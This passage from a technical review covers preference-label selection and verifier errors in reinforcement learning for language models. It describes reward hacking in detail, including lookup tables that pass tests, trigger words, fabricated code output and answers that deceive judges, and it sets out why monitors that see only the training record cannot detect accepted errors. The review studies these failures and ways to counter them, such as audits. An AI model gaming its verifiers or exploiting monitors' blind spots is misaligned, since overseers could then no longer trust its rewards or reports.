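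The experiment also suggests that writing responses can take more compute than labeling them. Writing 30 responses for every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, judging them all took another 600, and running the selection loop took 32. The team judged everything in advance so that it could compare many selection rules. A developer with one rule would judge only two responses per prompt, which would take about 40 GPU-hours, and writing the responses would then account for nearly 90% of the total. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, so it would take roughly 80 GPU-hours for all 60,000 prompts, while active selection on a sixth of them would take about 112.

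With a judge model, active selection doesn't save computing, but it produces a better policy at a similar cost. With human raters, labelling 10,000 pairs instead of 60,000 would save about 4,200 hours of work, at Gleave and Irving's figure of five minutes per comparison. Nobody has yet shown that the result holds with human labels, which may be noisier than a judge's ratings.

### Pairs from a single policy

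Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, published in April, studied online DPO, in which the policy itself writes the responses, a judge labels some pairs, the policy trains on them and the cycle repeats. They tested the rule from Muldrew and colleagues against random pairs with the same number of labels. The rule works in two stages:

1. It keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the policy gives low probability to its own responses.
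2. Among those prompts, it keeps the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, the reward calculated from the policy's own probabilities.

The policies were four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and easily fooled model, to models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The researchers measured how often each judge preferred the trained policy to the starting one, and checked whether training had lowered accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

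Active selection had no consistent advantage in win rate, and each cycle of selecting and updating took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Using a stronger judge, GPT-5-mini, didn't change the win-rate result. With that judge on the harmlessness task, active selection preserved benchmark accuracy better for every model tested, but random selection won more comparisons.

The benchmark check was important because, when DeBERTa was the judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points of benchmark accuracy. Weak proxy rewards can lead to this kind of overoptimisation, and neither way of choosing pairs reliably prevented it.

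Active selection did help in one case where training seemed unstable. Gemma-2B, trained for harmlessness on random pairs, lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy with one judge and 12.4 with another. The standard deviations were 15.9 and 14.1 points, which suggests that a few runs collapsed and the others were fine. With active selection, the average changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. The differences were much smaller for stronger base models, so Oh and colleagues regard active selection as a safeguard for unstable training and don't recommend it as a default.

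The paper acknowledges that its experiments covered only one active rule and two datasets, neither of them about code or long reasoning, and no model above 7 billion parameters. A rule that selects for variety, for example, might behave differently. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that every reasonable active rule helps, but not to show that none would.

### Why the two experiments disagree

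The second stage of Muldrew and colleagues' rule seems similar to DeltaUCB because both prefer large predicted gaps, but one study found no benefit and the other found a large one.

The most likely reason is the source of the responses. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a pair could include one response from a 671-billion-parameter model and another from a model a thousand times smaller. In online DPO, both responses come from the same policy and are usually of similar quality, so even the largest quality gap available may be small. Melikidze and colleagues tested DRTS on different pools of models, and the results support this explanation.

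| Models in the pool | Policy gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +11.2 |
| 15 largest | +1.7 |
| 15 smallest | +7.3 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +9.0 |

The same rule lost most of its benefit when only strong models were available to choose from. It kept most of its benefit with ten models of very different sizes, and writing the responses cost a third as much.

The source of the predicted gap may also matter. DPO weights each comparison by 1 minus the probability that the policy's implicit rewards already give to the judge's choice. The weight is 0.05 if that probability is 95%, and 0.5 if the policy has no preference. Choosing pairs with a large implicit gap therefore tends to select comparisons that the policy has already learned, and they produce a strong update only when the judge disagrees with the policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a separate reward model predicted the gap. The policy started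 out identical to its reference, so every pair began with a weight of 0.5. Neither experiment isolates this effect.

The results suggest that pairs with large gaps are worth looking for when the pool contains both good and bad responses and the labels will train a policy by DPO. Random pairs seem the sensible default when every candidate comes from one capable policy.

### An objection to classical designs

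Many active labelling methods borrow their criteria from decades of statistical work on how to choose experiments. In the notation of the Bayesian linear head, u² = zᵀH⁻¹z, where z is now the difference between two responses' features. A D-optimal design chooses the labels that maximize the determinant of H, and a G-optimal design minimizes the largest u of any pair.

Zhao and Jun (2026) object in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that both criteria depend only on how wide a confidence interval is, not on where it lies. If the score gap between two programs is between 1 and 5, the first program is better and another label can't change that. If the gap is between −0.2 and 0.3, the interval is much narrower, but the better program is still unknown.

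Their simpler method scores each pair by how far its interval would have to shrink before it no longer contained zero:

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − size of the estimated gap

In the earlier example, the new score is −2 for A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and 1.5 for C and B. The last two pairs have equally wide intervals, so they would tie on width alone. C and B are selected because their order is less certain, which gives them the higher score.

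Zhao and Jun show how many labels this can save. Suppose there are d pairs, each depending on its own feature, and the true gap is 1 for every pair except one, which has a small gap e. Ordering that pair correctly takes about 1/e² labels. A G-optimal method keeps labelling every pair equally until the hardest one is settled, which takes about d/e² labels. The new method drops each pair once its order is clear, and needs about d + 1/e². With 100 pairs and an e of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

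Their second algorithm has a more general guarantee. It divides the labels among pairs to minimise the largest ratio of u to the true gap, using estimates of the gaps that improve from round to round. With high probability it orders every pair correctly, and the number of labels depends on how hard the particular set of pairs is, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. The main term of the bound is within a constant factor of the fewest labels any method could use. That constant grows quickly with the largest gap, and is about 30 times larger for a gap of 5 than for a gap of 1.

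The guarantee assumes that the score is exactly a weighted sum of known features and that no two responses are tied. The algorithm also has to repeat all its questions at the end, because its confidence bound doesn't hold for questions chosen based on earlier answers.

In tests on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies, the simpler method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other active rules, averaged over 50 runs. These tests trained only a linear head on a frozen backbone. Zhao and Jun also used the trained heads to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the simpler method's choices higher than those of all five alternatives, although some confidence intervals included zero.

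This method selects close pairs, whereas DeltaUCB selects distant ones, because the two have different goals. Zhao and Jun count a reward model as successful if it orders every pair correctly, however small the gap. In the example with 100 pairs, about half of the labels go to a single pair in which raters would prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time. Ordering that pair correctly makes the reward model more accurate by their measure, but a policy that produced the slightly worse response would lose only 0.1 in reward. Zhao and Jun say that the link between a reward model's accuracy and the final policy is an open question.

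### Splitting a budget between kinds of label

A developer also has to decide what kind of label to buy. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider two AI models that each guess a value, such as how polite a request is. The developer can pay 1 for a person to say which guess is closer, or pay more for the true value, which also reveals the closer guess. If a true value costs 5, a developer with a budget of 1,000 could buy 200 true values, or 100 true values and 500 comparisons.

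The method assigns each item probabilities of receiving a true value, a comparison or nothing, and chooses them to minimise the variance of the final estimate within the budget. Some true values are always necessary, because a comparison shows which guess is closer but not how far off both are. Comparisons are worth adding only if they provide enough information for their price. The theory covers estimating a statistic, such as the relationship between hedging and politeness, and does not yet extend to training a policy.

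### Splitting a budget between objectives

Labels can also cover different objectives. A rater might judge one pair of responses for helpfulness and again for harmlessness, at twice the cost. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, treat each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate query. They train a small model for each objective to predict the label, and score a query by

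|policy's preference − predicted label| × novelty of the resulting update

Suppose the policy's implicit preference for response A is 80%, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 90% for helpfulness and 20% for harmlessness. The first factor is 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness, so the method would select harmlessness for labeling. If both probabilities are 50%, the score is zero, even though the rater's answer is as uncertain as it can be.

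Each method in the test had 1,800 labels, which came from reward models instead of people. The average rewards on a safety dataset with these two objectives were as follows.

| Model | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 8.56 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 | 5.46 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 | 9.31 | 8.98 | 9.66 |

Random selection beat both of the older active methods on all three models. The new method beat random selection, but on two other datasets, with four and five objectives, all four methods scored within a point of each other on a much larger scale. The reported margins of error cover repeated evaluations but not repeated training runs, so those small differences may be due to chance. Leaving out pairs on which the objectives conflict had a clearer effect, lowering the average reward in all nine combinations of model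 and dataset. A developer who discards such pairs as noise is probably losing useful labels.

### Splitting a budget between people

Ding and colleagues, who combine AI predictions of people's preferences with human labels, developed a method for dividing the human labels among people. In their main tests, human labels replaced 20% of the predictions. To decide which ones, the method compares the AI system's prediction p with the average prediction m of three larger models, and estimates the squared error as

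m × (1 − p)² + (1 − m) × p²

If p is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the estimated error is 0.65. If p is 0.5, the estimated error is 0.25, whatever the larger models predict. The method therefore sends confident predictions that are probably wrong to a human before it sends uncertain ones, while uncertainty sampling would send the uncertain ones first.

The developer can then give some people more weight, either because the application is meant for them or because the system predicts their preferences badly. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the population raised the quality of that group's labels by 9 to 10 points, on a scale where 100 means no squared error. However, the group then took up more than a third of the budget, and average quality across the whole population fell. Adding a strong preference for badly predicted people reduced the group's advantage to about 4 points and nearly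 eliminated the loss in average quality.

Policies trained on the resulting labels recovered 75% to 86% of the improvement that a complete set of true labels would have brought, compared with 40% to 49% for selection by entropy. But the absolute differences are small, and the method beat the strongest older active method by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average. The choice of whom to favour mattered even less by that stage. When Ding and colleagues varied the weights in two populations, no measure of how well the trained policy predicted the preferences of people in the training data changed by more than 0.13 points.

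## Errors a policy can exploit, and what audits add

Choosing labels carefully matters most when the reward has errors that the policy can learn to trigger. Suppose the coding assistant makes a genuine attempt in 99% of its responses, and 20% of those attempts succeed. In the other 1%, it writes a lookup table that passes the tests on every problem. The tests accept only about 1.2% of wrong programs, so J is about 0.99 and the verifier looks nearly perfect. But a lookup table always gets a reward of 1, while a genuine attempt gets 0.2 on average. In a large GRPO group, lookup tables therefore get an advantage of +1.95, and genuine attempts average −0.02.

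Updates therefore make lookup tables more common, which gives later updates more of them to reinforce. If most wrong programs come to be lookup tables, nearly every wrong program passes, and J falls to about 0 even though the tests haven't changed. Correct programs also earn 1, but each problem needs a different one, while the lookup-table trick works on every problem. The assistant may still learn to solve the problems before the trick spreads.

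### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors of this kind to a verifier for arithmetic problems, each a sum of three to six decimal numbers. They could compute every correct answer, so they could track both r~ and r* through 500 training steps. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each model solved per attempt.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
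|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector.

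The systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the same reward, which left GRPO with no signal, and accuracy stopped rising. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models added the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but when it was "python", they wrote code they could not run and made up its output.

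A plateau and a collapse also produce different models. Before training, Qwen solved 86% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training with the "Certainly" error it solved 90%, so the skill remained. After training with the "python" error it solved 4%. Both patterns appeared again with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Which triggers do the damage

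Any response containing either word received a reward of 1, so the size of the reward can't explain why one word was so much more harmful. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with the trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those responses are correct more often than other responses to the same problems.

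They trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that went with correct answers spread and led to a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first. Among phrases that went with wrong answers, common ones led to collapse, while rare ones faded as the model learned to solve the problems without them. "Rare" here means about 5%, since all the tested phrases had frequencies between 5% and 15%, and each phrase had a single run. A trigger that the policy never produces has no effect. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python"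 during training, and it learned normally.

A much lower frequency can be enough if earlier training has taught the model the exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models first learned from another model's solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

The effect of the trigger also depends on how reliably the verifier rewards it. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, training was almost normal. A correct answer always gets a reward of 1, so once a model solves more than half of the problems, solving them yields more reward on average than a trick that works half the time. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends only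 on the true reward, not on how often the verifier accepts the trigger.

A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start of training can even produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues restricted the verifier that accepted near misses to accepting only those on one side of the correct value. It then made fewer errors at first, but the trained models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A one-sided range probably teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

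### Judges with natural flaws

Planted triggers are easier to find than many real flaws, so real flaws may not lead to the same outcomes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, using either a weaker or a stronger language model to judge each answer against a list of criteria. The weaker judge agreed with a panel of reference models on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the stronger one on 92%. With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. The two stayed close together with the stronger judge.

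Gupta and Joshi report that, as training went on, the weaker judge was wrong about a growing share of the criteria it newly credited on the medical questions. That share rose from 39% to 65%, while the stronger judge's stayed between 15% and 21%.

Chance can decide whether a policy finds a flaw. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed. They also cite a study of programming tests with real gaps, which inflated the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. False positives did not become more common over 800 steps, which suggests that the policy had found no general way to produce them.

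### When each state reports only its own reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied whether an agent could work out for itself which rewards to distrust when the observed reward can differ from the true one in some states. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

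If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can do well in every case. Any world with true rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to keep the observed rewards the same. In one world the shower's reward is false and the kitchen's is real, and in the other it is the reverse. The agent sees the same things in both worlds and so behaves the same way, so its true rewards average 0.5 per step across the two. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

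Limiting the corruption does not necessarily prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues next assumed that observed rewards are correct in most states, that many states have high true rewards, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward can still lose almost everything if at least two states may be corrupt. With 25 states at risk, the worst-case loss is 0.96 per step out of a possible 1. This is because the agent ends up preferring one state, and in some world that fits all its observations, that state's observed reward is false.

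Corrupt rewards are hard to identify because each state is the only source of evidence about its own reward. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, at most one of two states is corrupt, and the robot observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. The true rewards could be 0 and 1 with neither state corrupt, 0 and 0 with a corrupt shower, or 1 and 1 with a corrupt kitchen.

Now suppose the robot can also ask about the shower's reward while it is in the kitchen, and about the kitchen's reward while it is in the shower. If it hears "kitchen 0, shower 1" in both places, those rewards must be correct, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, and at most one is.

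More generally, if at most k states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward in either of two ways:

- It observes that reward from a state known to be safe, such as a laboratory where people carefully evaluate the agent's behaviour.
- It observes that reward from more than 2k different states and takes a majority vote. With k = 2, five observers are enough, because at least three of them are right.

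This works only if corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on what the report is about. Five test suites with the same gap would all accept the same lookup table, so they count as only one source. The same is true of an ensemble of reward models that share an error.

When no independent evidence is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, choosing at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good ones are plentiful, the loss is at most about 0.06 per step. In a small grid with one corrupt tile and four good ones, Q-learning earned a true reward of about 0.01 per step, while quantilisation earned up to 0.77. The method depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones, and with only one good tile, the best version earned 0.38.

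### When accepted errors crowd out correct responses

Training a language model on a verifier's verdicts has the same weakness, because the verifier is the only source of evidence about each response. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) divide responses into correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so every rejected response is wrong.

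Let a be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and h the share of accepted responses that are errors. The policy then produces correct responses with probability a × (1 − h) and accepted errors with probability a × h. The reward depends only on a. For a small update,

change in correctness = (1 − h) × change in a − a × change in h

Suppose the reward accepts a share a = 0.6 of outputs, and a share h = 0.3 of the accepted outputs are wrong. If an update raises both a and h by 0.02, correctness gains 0.014 because more outputs are accepted and loses 0.012 because more of those accepted are wrong, so it still rises slightly. If a rises by 0.02 but h rises by 0.03, the loss is 0.018, and correctness falls while the reward rises.

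The share h can grow even though the two accepted groups earn the same reward. To see when, let s(group) be the gradient of the log of a group's total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The log-odds of an accepted response being an error change at the rate [s(errors) − s(correct)] · g, where g is the gradient of the expected reward.
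2. That gradient is g = a(1 − a) × [(1 − h) × s(correct) + h × s(errors) − s(rejected)].
3. Substituting g and dropping the positive factor a(1 − a), the share of errors grows exactly when

[s(errors) − s(correct)] · [s(correct) − s(rejected)] + h × |s(errors) − s(correct)|² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. For instance, the assistant might learn to return the expected outputs for the tested inputs, which is more typical of correct programs than of rejected ones, but even more typical of a lookup table. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with h if the directions stay the same, so errors can speed up their own spread.

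They checked the condition in a simulated bandit whose probabilities they could compute exactly. The leakage was −1 at the start and the squared distance was 4, so the share of errors should grow only if it started above 25%. When the share started at 10%, reward and correctness rose together. When it started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% correctness fell throughout. Changing only the features of the rejected responses could make the decline start earlier or prevent it, even with the same initial a and h.

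In the simplest case, there is one prompt, one response in each group and a separate parameter for each response, and the more common accepted response gains on the other. A rarer error can still gain on correct responses if responses share parameters, as when one trick works on many prompts, or if the total probability of correct responses is spread thinly over many of them. The condition applies only to the current policy and assumes exact, very small gradient steps, so it can hold at one point in training and fail later.

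### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that monitoring a training run can't guarantee finding the accepted errors without further knowledge of what counts as correct. This holds even if the monitor has access to everything the run produces, including the prompts, responses, verdicts, parameters and gradients. The proof compares two assignments, each a complete list of which responses are correct.

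1. Choose an assignment under which some accepted responses are correct and others are errors. For example, the loop is correct and the lookup table is an error.
2. Make a second assignment by swapping the labels of all the accepted responses. Now the lookup table is correct and the loop is an error. Rejected responses are wrong under both, so both assignments are compatible with the verifier.
3. Run training under each assignment with the same starting model and the same random choices. The model writes the same first response and gets the same verdict, so the update is the same. This repeats at every later step, and the two records are identical.
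4. A monitor that sees only the record must therefore give the same output in both cases.

Labeling the lookup table an error is right under one assignment and wrong under the other. Choosing labels at random doesn't help, because the error rates under the two assignments add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Knowing that errors exist doesn't help either, because both assignments contain some.

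A similar comparison shows that detection fails. Suppose some accepted responses are wrong under one assignment, while all accepted responses are correct under another. The records are again the same, so the monitor raises the alarm equally often in both cases, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

The swap also rules out a guarantee that an update will make accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. An update that makes lookup tables rarer does this under the first assignment, but under the second it makes correct responses rarer. A KL penalty doesn't provide this guarantee either. It can keep the probability of accepted errors within √(KL/2) of the reference policy's, which is 10 percentage points for a KL divergence of 0.02, but it doesn't determine whether that probability rises or falls.

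These results depend on several premises:

- Every assignment compatible with the verifier is possible.
- The verifier, the prompts and the definition of correctness stay fixed.
- Neither the training algorithm nor the monitor gets information about correctness from elsewhere.
- The aim is a guarantee that covers all the possible assignments, not success on one particular task.

The assumption that the verifier has no false negatives isn't essential. Allowing false negatives only adds assignments to the list, and the indistinguishable ones are still on it.

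The argument's first premise can fail when prior knowledge is available. Anyone who knows that fib(2) should be 1 can rule out the assignment in which the lookup table is correct. A monitor that reads code and understands the task can do the same, so the proof doesn't rule out success by such monitors. It does show that their success comes from prior knowledge of the task, because further verdicts from the same verifier give no information about which accepted responses are right.

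### Correcting training with audits

An audit reveals whether an accepted response is correct. Training can then include an update that makes the errors that audits find less likely, but this may also make correct responses less likely, because the same parameters affect the probabilities of both.

Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient, a method they call projected audit correction. The remaining correction does not immediately change the acceptance rate. Accepted responses are either correct or errors, so any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

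Suppose a model has two parameters. The probability of errors has gradient (1, −0.5) and the probability of correct responses has gradient (1, 0.5), so the reward gradient is their sum, (2, 0). The unprojected correction moves the parameters along (−1, 0.5), which lowers the probability of errors at a rate of 1.25 but also lowers the probability of correct responses at a rate of 0.75. Removing the component along the reward gradient leaves (0, 0.5), which lowers the probability of errors and raises the probability of correct responses, both at a rate of 0.25.

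The correction must also be strong enough to reduce errors. In this example, the ordinary reward update raises the probability of errors at a rate of 2, so errors fall only if the correction's weight is above 8. Moya and colleagues prove that, with complete audit coverage, a sufficiently strong correction achieves selective control at the current policy. They also bound the share of errors over a training interval, provided the correction stays effective throughout.

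Partial audits can work if the errors they find point in roughly the same direction as the rest. When auditing at random, the developer can weight each error found by the inverse of its chance of being audited, which makes the estimate right on average. An error with a 25% chance of being audited counts four times. If audits are very sparse, the estimate is noisy and a single update may fail to reduce errors.

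In a bandit with a small neural network as its policy, the projected correction lowered the probability of errors and raised the probability of correct responses. The unprojected correction initially lowered both. When the audits covered only a small, fixed fraction of the errors, the probability of errors was still high at the end.

The language-model experiment had Qwen2-0.5B replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned a full reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the verifier accepted and 40% responses that it rejected, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

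| Training | Correct on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With a quarter of accepted responses audited | 95.2% |
| With every accepted response audited | 97.2% |

Under GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses. The result from auditing a quarter of accepted responses is more useful than the result from auditing all of them, since a developer who audited every accepted response could reward correctness directly. However, the experiment was a favourable test because accepted errors were as common as correct responses in the initial training mixture, which made them easy for audits to find. If only one accepted response in 1,000 were an error, auditing a quarter of the 1,000 would miss it three times out of four.

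### How much trusted checking is enough

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. When they used the perfect verifier on one step in ten, runs that had previously plateaued were merely delayed. In the "python" case, training still collapsed at that rate, though a little more slowly. Using the perfect verifier on every second step prevented the collapse.

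In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted everything and gave no signal, so the models learned only from the steps with trusted rewards. The verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1, so a developer could not safely return to using it alone.

This remedy checks whole batches, but between checks the flawed verifier still rewards the trigger in full. Moya and colleagues' correction counteracts known errors in every round, which may be why auditing a quarter of accepted responses was enough. The tasks were too different to compare the results directly.

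Just noticing a problem takes fewer audits. If 10% of accepted responses are errors, 29 random audits have a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1% are errors, it takes about 300. Audits have to continue during training because a policy can spread an error within 50 steps, and each audit adds to the query cost.

Choosing which problems to check can make a fixed number of checks more effective. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which most rewards come from the model's own answers, with true labels for a small set of selected problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the paper's method chose the problems, but not when they were picked at random.

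Choosing which problems to label can increase the number of errors corrected. Suppose the model's majority answer is wrong on 130 of 500 problems and the developer can buy 100 labels. Labeling problems at random would correct about 26 wrong answers and leave 104, because most of the labels would go to problems the majority already gets right, where they change nothing. Labeling only problems the majority gets wrong would correct 100 and leave 30. Targeting may help less with preference labels, because the most uncertain pairs are often close calls, where a correct label makes little difference.

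Other kinds of sparse checking have also worked. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, rewarding the majority answer only if it passed a formal proof check gave an average score of 35.40, versus 35.56 for training on true answers. A developer can also audit the verifier itself. Another team sampled 16 programs per task to find the tests most likely to reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected false positives.

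All of these methods need a check that the policy can't fool. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to produce answers that also deceived the stronger judge used as the gold standard. An audit with that judge would have counted those answers as successes.
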